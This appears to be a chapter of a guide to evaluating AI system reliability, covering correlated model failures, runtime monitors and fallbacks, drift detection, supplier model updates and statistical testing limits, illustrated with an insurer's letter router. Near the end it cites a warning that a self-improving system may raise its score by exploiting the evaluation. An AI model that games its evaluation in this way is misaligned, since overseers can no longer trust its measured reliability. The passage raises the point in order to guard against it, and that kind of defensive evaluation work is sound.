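Choosing models that differ from one another can make majority voting somewhat more reliable. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how well two models' answers compress together, after adjusting for length and character frequencies. Answers that share a structure compress better as a pair. The measure needs only responses to open-ended prompts, not graded test answers. From 38 models, they picked the most diverse groups of five and compared them with equally capable groups on ten benchmarks.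 The diverse groups reached a wrong majority on 11.4% of questions, compared with 12.7% for the other groups, and a correct majority on 72.4%, compared with 71.6%. When four of the five models had to agree, the diverse groups left more questions unanswered but were no more accurate on the rest.

The insurer should therefore test its best single router first, and then check whether a vote beats it on the same letters.

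### A certificate from measured joint failures

The range of 3.1% to 6.9% for three routers came from looking for the best and worst cases that fit the measured pair rates. Bhardwaj and colleagues build a certificate in the same way, for the probability that all the components succeed:

1. Run the components on the same demands and count how often each one, each pair and, if possible, each group of three succeeds.
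2. Put a confidence interval around each of these rates, wide enough that all the intervals are right at once with 95% confidence.
3. List every pattern of success and failure, of which four components have 2⁴ = 16. Then find the probabilities for these patterns that fit all the intervals and make success of all components as rare as possible.

Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, solves the last step. The resulting minimum is a lower bound that holds for any kind of dependence, as long as the demands are drawn independently from the same population.

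For four agents running the same model on 717 missions, the rates for single agents and pairs gave a floor of 24.6% on how often all four would succeed. Adding the rates for groups of three raised the floor to 41.2%. All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the missions. Because they had all run on the same missions, an evaluator could have counted those successes directly, which would support a floor of about 50%. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow for this direct count when the whole system has been run. Their certificate is useful when a team has tested parts of a system together but never all of it.

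It also covers only the case where every component must succeed. For a redundant system, the evaluator would have to change the quantity that the last step minimises. The number of patterns doubles with each component, so a chain of fifty has too many to compute.

Calculating the floor from a fitted standard statistical model of dependence can be unreliable, even with more data. In one simulation, the true pattern matched the fitted model on every single and pair rate but not on the rate for all three components together. A floor meant to hold 95% of the time held in 36% of trials with 250 missions and in 1% of trials with 2,000, because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

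### Redundant object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each thing it recognises in an image, so it can be right about one object and wrong about another. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) defines two metrics for groups of detectors. Both start from a list of the real objects and any false detections in each image. Cov_OD is the average share of these items that at least one detector gets right, and Cer_OD is the average share that all of them get right. If two detectors both find a pedestrian, only one finds a bicycle and neither finds a dog, Cov_OD is 2/3 and Cer_OD is 1/3. The share that any voting rule gets right lies between the two.

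Nagao and Machida tested the metrics on images from a driving simulator. A single detector scored 80.6% on both metrics. Adding four different detectors widened the range to 62.8–95.6%, while giving the original detector four extra camera views instead widened it to 68.7–90.3%.

Majority voting gave less impressive results within that range. Its mean average precision, a common score for detectors, rose from 0.522 with one model to 0.609 with four, then fell to 0.559 with five. The score fell with each extra camera, partly because the test evaluated every view against what the central camera could see.

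Cov_OD is an upper bound, and adding a detector never lowers it, however poor the detector is. The pair with the highest Cov_OD, at 92.9%, scored at most 0.551 under the voting rules, while its better member scored 0.570 alone. The metrics are useful for ruling out pairs that share too many errors, but the team still has to test the vote itself.

### A second model as reviewer

A reviewer has to catch the first model's errors without flagging too many correct answers. Suppose a second router also labels each letter, and a clerk decides whenever the labels differ. With φ = 0.6, the second router also mislabels 62% of the letters that the first one mislabels. If it picks the same wrong label in 60% of those cases, as in the exam questions, the comparison misses 37% of the first router's errors and catches 63%. It also flags 2% of the letters that the first router labelled correctly. An independent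 reviewer with the same accuracy would catch 97% of the errors.

Kim and colleagues found that when one model's answers were used to mark other models, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. A weak reviewer would therefore raise many false objections against a strong router. The insurer might gain more from a reviewer with different information, such as the customer's policy record.

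### A monitor with a fallback

When a runtime monitor raises an alarm, it hands the demand to a fallback such as a clerk or an older model. The monitor and the fallback can both fail, so the evaluator needs five numbers. The component fails on a share p of demands. The monitor catches a share d of those failures and raises a false alarm on a share a of the correct outputs. The fallback succeeds with probability s₁ when the component failed and s₂ when the component was right.

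The system can then fail in three ways. The monitor misses a failure, the fallback fails after a justified alarm, or the fallback spoils an answer that was right:

Residual risk = p(1 − d) + p × d × (1 − s₁) + (1 − p) × a × (1 − s₂)

The table takes a router with p = 5% and a monitor that catches 80% of its failures:

| Fallback | False-alarm rate | Missed failures | Fallback fails after justified alarm | Fallback spoils a right answer | Residual risk |
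|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk (s₁ = 90%, s₂ = 99%) | 10% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Older router (s₁ = 30%, s₂ = 90%) | 10% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 4.8% |
| Older router (s₁ = 30%, s₂ = 90%) | 20% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 5.7% |

The last design is worse than having no monitor. A monitor reduces the risk only if the failures that the fallback repairs outnumber the right answers that it spoils:

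p × d × s₁ > (1 − p) × a × (1 − s₂)

The evaluator should measure s₁ on letters that the router got wrong, because the fallback may also fail on a smudged letter. The clerks' workload also matters. In the first row, the monitor sends 13.5% of all letters to clerks, well above the 8% limit in the router's requirement. To meet that limit at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%.

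Many monitors raise an alarm when an input is too far from the training data, a distance often measured using the network's internal activity. This works if failures are concentrated among unfamiliar inputs, which is not guaranteed. For example, a network may misread an ambiguous letter on a standard form but correctly read a clear one on unfamiliar pink paper.

The aircraft-taxiing system described earlier had a related monitor. Its pass rate and its effect on heading accuracy imply that it caught roughly a third of the wrong headings and rejected about one in nine of the correct ones. This halved the calculated risk, because the system could take another image and a failure required several errors. Such a monitor would help the insurer much less, since one wrong label is enough to send a letter to the wrong department. A monitor that checks one letter at a time can also miss a gradual change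 in the post as a whole.

The monitor's position also matters for an agent that makes payments. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish blocking an action before it happens from withholding its result afterwards, and only blocking can stop an irreversible payment. The designer also has to decide whether the system blocks the action when the monitor crashes (fail-closed) or lets it through unchecked (fail-open). Bhardwaj and colleagues advise recording these crashes separately, because counting them as successes or failures would distort the measured reliability.

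### Models that can decline to answer

A language model can act as its own monitor if it recognises when it does not know an answer and declines to give one. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, tests this with factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined.

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 88% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, against 48% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced both. If the same rates applied to 50 letters that a router could not label correctly, Gemini 3 Pro would mislabel 44 and pass six to a clerk, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would mislabel 24 and pass on 26.

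Knowing facts and sorting letters are different tasks, so the insurer would have to measure the hallucination rate on its own letters. It would also have to count how many letters each model declines, because a model that declined every letter would have a rate of zero.

### A simple controller behind a learned one

For machines that move, engineers can sometimes use a fallback with proven behaviour. In the Simplex architecture, a learned controller normally drives the machine, and a simple controller serves as the backup. At every step, a switch checks whether the backup could still keep the machine safe if it took over at the next step. If not, the backup takes over now. Engineers prove that the backup and the switch are safe, which is feasible because both are simple, and they don't have to prove anything about the learned controller.

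A warehouse robot that moves at 2 metres per second and whose backup controller brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the switch to the backup controller checks the distance every tenth of a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before braking starts. If the distance sensor can also be wrong by 0.3 metres, the switch has to act at a measured distance of 2.5 metres. On a wet floor where braking drops to 0.8 metres per second squared, the stopping distance alone is 2.5 metres, which leaves no margin for the delay or the sensor error. A proof that the robot will stop in time therefore holds only under its assumptions about the floor, the delay and the sensor.

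If the switch gets its obstacle data from the same neural network as the learned controller, neither can respond to an obstacle that the network misses. A separate laser scanner would remove that shared cause of failure, though dust might still obstruct both the scanner and the camera. A robot that brakes at every doubtful reading also delivers fewer parcels.

The insurer can apply the same idea to payments with a fixed rule that blocks any payment above the policy's limit, whatever the router and the reader output. But no simple rule can prove that a letter is a complaint, so reducing the router's ordinary mistakes still requires a clerk, a reviewer or a better router.

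## Does an evaluation still hold when operating conditions or models change?

Every figure so far for the insurer's service comes from letters in a past test. The customers, the case types, the scanning software or the language model behind the router may have changed by the time the service handles new letters. A little arithmetic can adjust the old results for some of these changes, but others make the results unusable.

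### Five kinds of change

Write x for a letter and y for its correct label. An evaluator can then separate five kinds of change:

| What changes | Example for the insurer | Can staff see it without correct labels? |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of inputs x (covariate shift) | More customers write by hand | Yes, by counting handwritten letters |
| The frequency of outcomes y (label shift) | A storm brings in a wave of claims | Partly, from the labels the router assigns |
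| The relation between x and y (concept drift) | A regulator rules that a letter about a late payment is a complaint | No |
| Upstream software | A new scanning program loses the policy number on some forms | Often, as missing fields or late data |
| The model itself | The supplier replaces the language model behind the router | Yes if the supplier announces it, otherwise only with regular test prompts |

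The "partly" in the second row is based on this calculation. Suppose the router correctly labels 95% of claims and mislabels 5% of other letters as claims. If the share of letters labelled as claims rises from 50% to 68%, the true share of claims has risen from 50% to (0.68 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 70%. The calculation fails if people describe storm damage in words that confuse the router, because the 95% rate then no longer holds.

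One event often causes several changes at once. If the insurer buys a competitor, it may acquire customers who write by hand, complain more often and send their post through a different scanner.

### Reweighting the reader's errors

Suppose the reader errs on 1% of typed letters and 12% of handwritten ones. Its overall error rate is the average of the two, weighted by the operational profile:

Error rate = share typed × 1% + share handwritten × 12%

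When 10% of letters are handwritten, the model's error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%. When 40% are handwritten, the same model's error rate is 5.4%, and by the product rule the reliability of the whole service falls from 93.0% to 89.9%. The evaluator can update both figures by counting the handwritten letters, without collecting new labels.

Reweighting cannot estimate the error rate on kinds of letter that were absent from the test. If phone photographs come to make up 5% of the post, the reader's error rate on them could be anything from 0% to 100%. If the error rate on the other 95% stays at 5.4%, the overall rate will be between 5.1% and 10.1%.

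Reweighting also assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same. The 12% error rate for handwriting comes from the insurer's old customers. Suppose the competitor's customers write less clearly, so the reader gets 20% of their handwritten letters wrong, and they send three quarters of all the handwriting. The overall error rate is then 7.8%, but reweighting still gives 5.4%. To check whether the handwriting error rate has changed, the insurer has to label some of the new letters. In a sample of 200 handwritten ones, it should expect about 24 errors if the rate is still 12% and 40 if it is 20%.

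### Clinical models at new hospitals

Hospitals provide some of the best field evidence, because they record what later happened to each patient. The US health-records company Epic sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Researchers evaluate it by AUROC, the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

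Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies (total cohort 922,754) and found an AUC of 0.65. Moving to new hospitals may explain only part of the gap. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which may have inflated its performance in Epic's own tests.

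Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters. Each of the four health systems had first tuned the model on its own records:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who develop sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
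| Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The AUROC compared well with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86, but the threshold did not transfer. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The share of flags that are correct, shown in the last column, also depends on how common sepsis is. If sepsis became half as common at Emory and nothing else changed, that share would fall from about a quarter to about 15%, while the AUROC stayed the same.

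Local routines mattered too. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, compared with 10% at Emory. The study left these patients out, so the AUROC doesn't cover them, but a hospital relying on the alerts would still miss them.

The alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the tests and treatments used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues consider a large effect unlikely because the sepsis rates matched those of earlier years.

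### Unchanged models that aged

A model can also deteriorate without being moved to a new setting. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives AUROC and calibration slope. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predicted risks are too extreme.

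| System | AUROC before use | AUROC after six months | Slope before use | Slope in first six months | Slope after six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Calibration generally worsened first. In the first six months, the ward and sepsis models ranked patients almost as well as before, but their predicted risks had already become unreliable. For the insurer, poor calibration would matter most if the router passed letters to a clerk whenever its confidence fell below a fixed level.

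Missing and late inputs were much more closely associated with the loss of calibration than changes in patients' demographics were. Staff could see missing inputs immediately, whereas the correct answers took between a day and eight weeks to arrive. These associations come from four anonymised systems and do not prove that missing data caused the decline, but they do suggest that the insurer should count empty fields in the reader's output, which takes almost no effort.

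Learned models often degrade as they age, but not always. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study by Vela and colleagues that found degradation in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but cautions that this figure is not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

### Language models that someone else runs

Many organisations rent a language model from a supplier, who decides when to retire it. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) examined moves to newer commercial models, running each item 50 times to separate real changes from run-to-run variation. In all nine comparisons, some items reliably improved and others reliably got worse. Even where the average rose, up to 8.3% of items got worse. The insurer's router could likewise become more accurate overall but start misrouting one broker's letters, which it had always handled correctly.

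When a model is replaced with a newer version, the prompt affects how much its judgements change. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 made 4.8% of judgements worse with a direct prompt and 11.5% worse with a prompt that led the model through a rubric. The paper suggests that a small change at one step of the rubric can alter the final judgement.

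*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families and found no signal that predicted in every case which items would get worse. The new model's confidence was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, but comparing the two versions' probabilities worked better on harder mathematics and code.

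Quality can also fall when the model stays the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes worse answers from its Claude models in August and early September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One bug lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025). Users complained in early August, but the company could not at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month.

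In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) traces the complaints to three product changes that affected different users at different times. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* confirms that the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, was unaffected. A test through the API would therefore have found nothing wrong, so a team should test with the same product and settings that its users have.

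### Drift tests

A drift test compares recent data with reference data and raises an alarm if they differ by more than chance would explain. For text, *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which doesn't require correct answers, on features such as word count. The test finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, such as the difference between the shares of old and new replies under 50 words.

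Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect much smaller changes by looking at the probabilities behind the text:

1. Send the model the one-letter prompt "x" several times. Each time, request a single token of output and the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Repeat this later, and average each token's log probability over the old and the new samples separately.
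3. Compute S, the mean absolute difference between the old and new averages.
4. Pool the samples, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the real one. If this is rare, the model has probably changed.

The test could detect a single step of further training in altered versions of five small models. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. But only 23% of the services the team could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned the log probabilities that the test needs.

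Testing a service every hour at the usual 5% significance level would produce about 438 false alarms a year, even if the service never changed. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for over four months, they therefore reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, or about one per service every 14 months, and 34 of them affected models with openly published weights.

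No supplier confirmed any of the earlier suspected changes that the team asked about. Two declined to give details and two did not reply. The strict rule probably missed small changes. It could also miss slow ones because it compared each 24-hour window only with the one before. The test also does not show whether a change made the answers worse.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) names false alarms, missed changes and cost as the quantities to minimise. Delay matters as well. Suppose the insurer samples 200 letters a day, of which 10% are normally handwritten, and sets an alarm for days with unusually many:

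| Handwritten letters that trigger the alarm | False alarms per year | Average days to notice a rise to 12% | Average days to notice a rise to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 or more | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 33 or more | 1 | 27 | 1 |

The higher limit is better here. A rise to 12% increases the reader's error rate only from 2.1% to 2.3%, so a 27-day delay does little harm. The test's sensitivity should depend on how much harm a shift would cause.

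Tests on inputs cannot detect that the regulator has changed its definition of a complaint. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists declining performance despite stable inputs as a sign of drift, and the insurer needs freshly labelled letters to measure that decline.

Counts of real failures can also mislead, because failures tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed monthly records of self-driving tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019, counting how often cars left autonomous mode per mile driven. Waymo's rate appeared to fall by about 2% a month, but its monthly counts had twice the variance that independent events would produce. Correcting for this showed that the fall could have been chance. Cruise's fall of 7% a month remained clear after the correction.

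### When to retrain

An alarm is a reason to look for the cause before retraining. If the new scanning program loses policy numbers, the insurer should repair the program, because a reader retrained on the damaged pages still could not recover the missing numbers. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise treats retraining as an option once the cause is known, and recommends a plan for returning to the previous version.

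Recalibrating a model may be enough to avoid retraining it. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review on diabetic kidney disease, recommends first correcting the intercept and slope of a model's predicted risks, and retraining only if that fails. This changes the predicted risks but normally leaves the ranking of patients unchanged.

*Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three clinical models from 2014 to 2023 and updated each one when its calibration drifted. The mortality model needed two recalibrations, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The updates stabilised the calibration of the mortality and pneumonia models but did not restore their accuracy, while the readmission model recovered both calibration and accuracy.

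Architects can treat retraining as one tactic among several. *Self-Adaptation for Machine Learning Based Systems* proposes a set of such tactics and adapts a standard control loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) to choose among them. *Self-Adapting Machine Learning-based Systems via a Probabilistic Model Checking Framework* (2024) separately estimates how much retraining would improve the component and how much that improvement would benefit the system. A probabilistic model checker then compares the possible strategies. On a public dataset of real fraud-detection data, its choices came significantly closer to the optimum than retraining on a fixed schedule or in reaction to events.

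The insurer can make a rough version of this comparison by hand. Suppose it receives 1,000 letters a day, each reading error costs $5 to correct, and retraining for $30,000 would cut the error rate on handwriting from 12% to 6%. If 40% of the letters are handwritten, retraining prevents 24 errors a day and pays for itself in 250 days. If only 10% are, it takes 1,000 days, and the mix of letters may well have changed again by then.

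Alternatively, clerks could type out the handwritten letters at $1 each. When 40% of letters are handwritten, this costs $400 a day and prevents at most 48 errors, which saves at most $240. If each error cost $10, the clerks would be worth paying while the insurer prepared the retraining. The reader's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the insurer can't make this choice from accuracy alone.

Evidence for automatic retraining in live systems is limited. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, reports that this evidence comes largely from retrospective, simulated or synthetic data. It also finds that thresholds for action are still poorly specified.

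### Checking an old system model against new data

A probabilistic model of the whole system, such as the Markov chain for the taxiing aircraft, depends on error rates measured in one environment. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely such a model is to still apply in a different environment.

One method starts with a model, like the one for the braking car, that gives each error rate as a range and so guarantees a minimum probability of success. It then uses data collected in the new environment to calculate the probability that the new rates fall inside the old ranges.

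The insurer's reader made 24 errors in 200 old handwritten letters, which gives a range of about 8% to 17% for its error rate. Suppose it makes 30 errors in 150 new ones. If the evaluator starts by treating all error rates as equally likely, the probability that the new rate lies in the old range is only about 15%. The insurer should then stop relying on any bound it calculated from that range.

When a component has many possible outputs, all of their probabilities must fall within their ranges at once. Peper and colleagues draw thousands of sets of probabilities that are plausible given the new data and calculate the share that meet this condition. They repeat this for every state of the system, such as each position of a vehicle, and report the median share.

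In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, and the agent's actual rate was 100%. Four new datasets from the same environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78. Ten environments with a constant error added to the estimates all scored 0, and the agent's success rate in them ranged from 2.5% to 50.5%.

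The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the task was easy because Peper and colleagues left out milder shifts. They could not say for certain whether those environments still matched the model. Summarizing the scores by their median is also risky for safety, because the median can be high even when nearly half the states no longer fit the model, and those states might be the ones at the edge of the taxiway. The formal guarantee applies to the most conservative version of the method, which uses the lowest score instead of the median.

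Wider ranges make a match more likely but lower the success rate that the model can guarantee. A poor match does not prove that the system has become unsafe, because the system may have improved. If the reader's error rate on handwriting fell to 2%, for example, it would lie outside the old range. The evaluator would then rebuild the model with the new data and probably get a better guarantee.

### Which evidence expires

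Pan and colleagues argue that evidence for a reliability claim is valid only while the stated conditions remain materially unchanged. Any change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow therefore calls for a record of the change and a new test of the affected parts. For the insurer, this could mean:

| Change | Evidence that expires | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| More handwriting | Overall error rates | Error rates for each kind of letter, if a small sample confirms them |
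| A new kind of letter | Overall error rates | Error rates for the known kinds |
| A new definition of a complaint | The router's accuracy, and the old labels it affects | The reader's accuracy |
| A new reader | The reader's accuracy, and the router's, which the team measured on the old reader's text | Tests of the payment rules |
| A new model or prompt in the router | The router's accuracy, its run-to-run variation, and how often it fails together with a second router or escapes the monitor | The test letters and their labels |
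| A new model that grades replies | Comparisons between old and new grades | The stored replies, which the new model can grade again |

The last row is easy to overlook because the service itself has not changed. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of language models that mark essays, and all five changed how severely the model marked. One update of Anthropic's Sonnet raised a standard measure of agreement by 0.03 to 0.06, and the next lowered it by 0.09 to 0.13. A team that changes its grading model between two evaluations could mistake the resulting change in scores for a change in its own product.

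*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) proposes controlling unannounced supplier updates with written rules for what the model may do, tests grouped by risk type, and a gate that blocks any version that fails the tests. In exploratory trials on several model versions, the targeted tests found regressions that overall scores missed. A gate works only if the customer can stay on the old version or switch to a fallback. If the supplier changes a hosted model without notice, the new version is already answering users by the time a test fails.

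Some systems update themselves, such as a router that learns every night from the clerks' corrections, or an agent that keeps notes on past cases. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways to assess them: repeating the assessment after every change, or obtaining guarantees about the adaptation process itself. Pan and colleagues favour treating each lasting self-update as a repair. It gets a version number and an independent test, the team compares the failure rates before and after the update, and a person confirms any change with serious consequences.

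If each test takes 1,000 newly labelled letters, nightly learning is impractical. The insurer could collect the corrections, update the router once a month and leave it unchanged in between. Reusing the same test letters would save labelling but would be risky. If each worthless update has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64%. Pan and colleagues also warn that a self-improving system may raise its score by exploiting the evaluation. Each update should therefore be tested on letters that were not used to produce or select an earlier one.

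## How sure can an evaluator be that a requirement is met?

Suppose the insurer requires that fewer than one letter in 1,000 leads to a payment to the wrong person. As long as the service and the kind of letters it receives stay the same, the true rate of such payments is fixed but unknown. An evaluator can only test some letters and then state how confident they are that the rate is below the limit. In the statement "below 0.1%, with 95% confidence", 0.1% is the limit on the service's error rate, while 95% indicates how strongly the test results support the claim that the service meets it. Testing ten times as many letters could make the evaluator much more confident without making the service any safer.

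### Tests without a failure

The best possible test result is no failures at all. If each letter independently has a probability p of causing a wrong payment, n letters in a row pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluator looks for the failure rate at which such a clean run would be rare, say a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 letters without a wrong payment, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. This upper limit is called a confidence bound. A bound of one in a million requires about three million letters without a wrong payment. At 1,000 letters a day, the insurer receives 3,000 in three days and three million in just over eight years.

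The same 3,000 letters also support a bound of 0.023% at 50% confidence or 0.15% at 99%, so a bound means little without its confidence level.

A single wrong payment raises the number of letters needed for the 0.1% bound from 3,000 to about 4,740. The zero-failure test also often rejects systems that meet the requirement. A service with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 letters without a failure. A test of about 17,000 letters that allows up to ten failures gives the same 95% confidence, and the same service would pass it about 76% of the time.

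The formula applies to independent demands, so ten clean runs on each of 300 letters may count as no more than 300 demands, which support a bound of only 1%.

### What the evaluator believed before the test

The 95% is a classical confidence level, which means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, a run with this few failures would happen at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the service meets its requirement, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. To get that probability, the evaluator also needs a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that expresses what they believed before the test. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test results to give the posterior, which expresses what they should believe afterwards.

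Suppose good services pay the wrong person on 0.01% of letters and bad ones on 0.2%. If half of all services that reach this stage are good, a service that processes 3,000 letters without a failure has a 99.7% probability of being good. If only one in 100 is good, the probability is 75%. The classical bound on the failure rate is 0.1% in both cases.

Evaluators rarely know such proportions. One common choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After n clean tests, the probability that the rate is below a limit b is then

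1 − (1 − b)ⁿ⁺¹

For 3,000 letters and a limit of 0.1%, this gives 95.0%, almost the same as the classical answer. But a uniform prior implies a 50% chance that the service fails on more than half of all letters, which no insurer would believe of a service it was about to launch. Zhao and colleagues warn that when failures are rare or absent, the conclusion depends heavily on such unjustified assumptions.

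An evaluator's confidence can also come almost entirely from a strong prior. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, consider a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure. They ask what an observer must have believed before the test to give the program a 50% chance of running another million hours without failure after it. In one of their solutions, the observer already gave it a 46% chance, so the test added only four percentage points.

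### The limits of testing

Starting from a prior meant to represent ignorance, Littlewood and Strigini derive a simple rule. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of running for another million. Some safety requirements are far stricter. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

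Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, reached a similar conclusion the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take about 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs along the way does not shorten the wait enough. They fitted a trend to the failure rates of six programs as successive bugs were removed, and estimated that finding just the last bug that kept each program from the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, and each later one takes longer to find and improves the program less.

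Butler and Finelli also describe an exception. If a system receives inputs slowly in use but testers can run them quickly, it becomes practical to test against even extreme targets. The insurer's service roughly fits this description. At a tenth of a second per letter, a computer could process three million stored letters in three and a half days. But someone has to establish the right answer for each letter, which would take a clerk 50,000 hours at one letter a minute.

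Littlewood and Strigini (2011) return to their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and find its basic message still valid, although technical progress has changed some details. Cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the oracle, the person or program that decides whether an output is correct. The lowest failure probability that testing can support depends on the system and on what evidence a team can collect about it, so they reject the common reading of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one in 10,000.

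Standards have not resolved the difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest safety level, while another part recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. An alternative is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that British guidelines for nuclear plants never credited safety-critical software with a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to achieve it through separate safety mechanisms.

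### Counting miles

The best-known version of this argument for learned components concerns driverless cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far cars would have to drive to match or beat American drivers, who in 2013 had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles:

| To show with 95% confidence that the rate is | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
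|---|---|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row allows for failures and gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock note that the human death rate used as the target also changes, and had fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

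How do real fleets compare? From 2009 to 2015, the cars of Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had 11 crashes. Four of those were serious enough to require an official report. That is about 308 per 100 million miles, but with so few events the 95% interval runs from 84 to 788, or from less than half the human rate to four times that rate. Zhao and colleagues put Waymo's test mileage at more than 20 million in 2020, and Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had covered 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The table shows how much such distances can establish:

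| Miles driven | Deaths expected at the human rate | Reported injuries expected at the human rate | Upper bound on the death rate if nobody died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million | 0.01 | 1 | 211 times the human rate |
| 20 million | 0.2 | 15 | 14 times |
| 100 million | 1.1 | 77 | 2.7 times |

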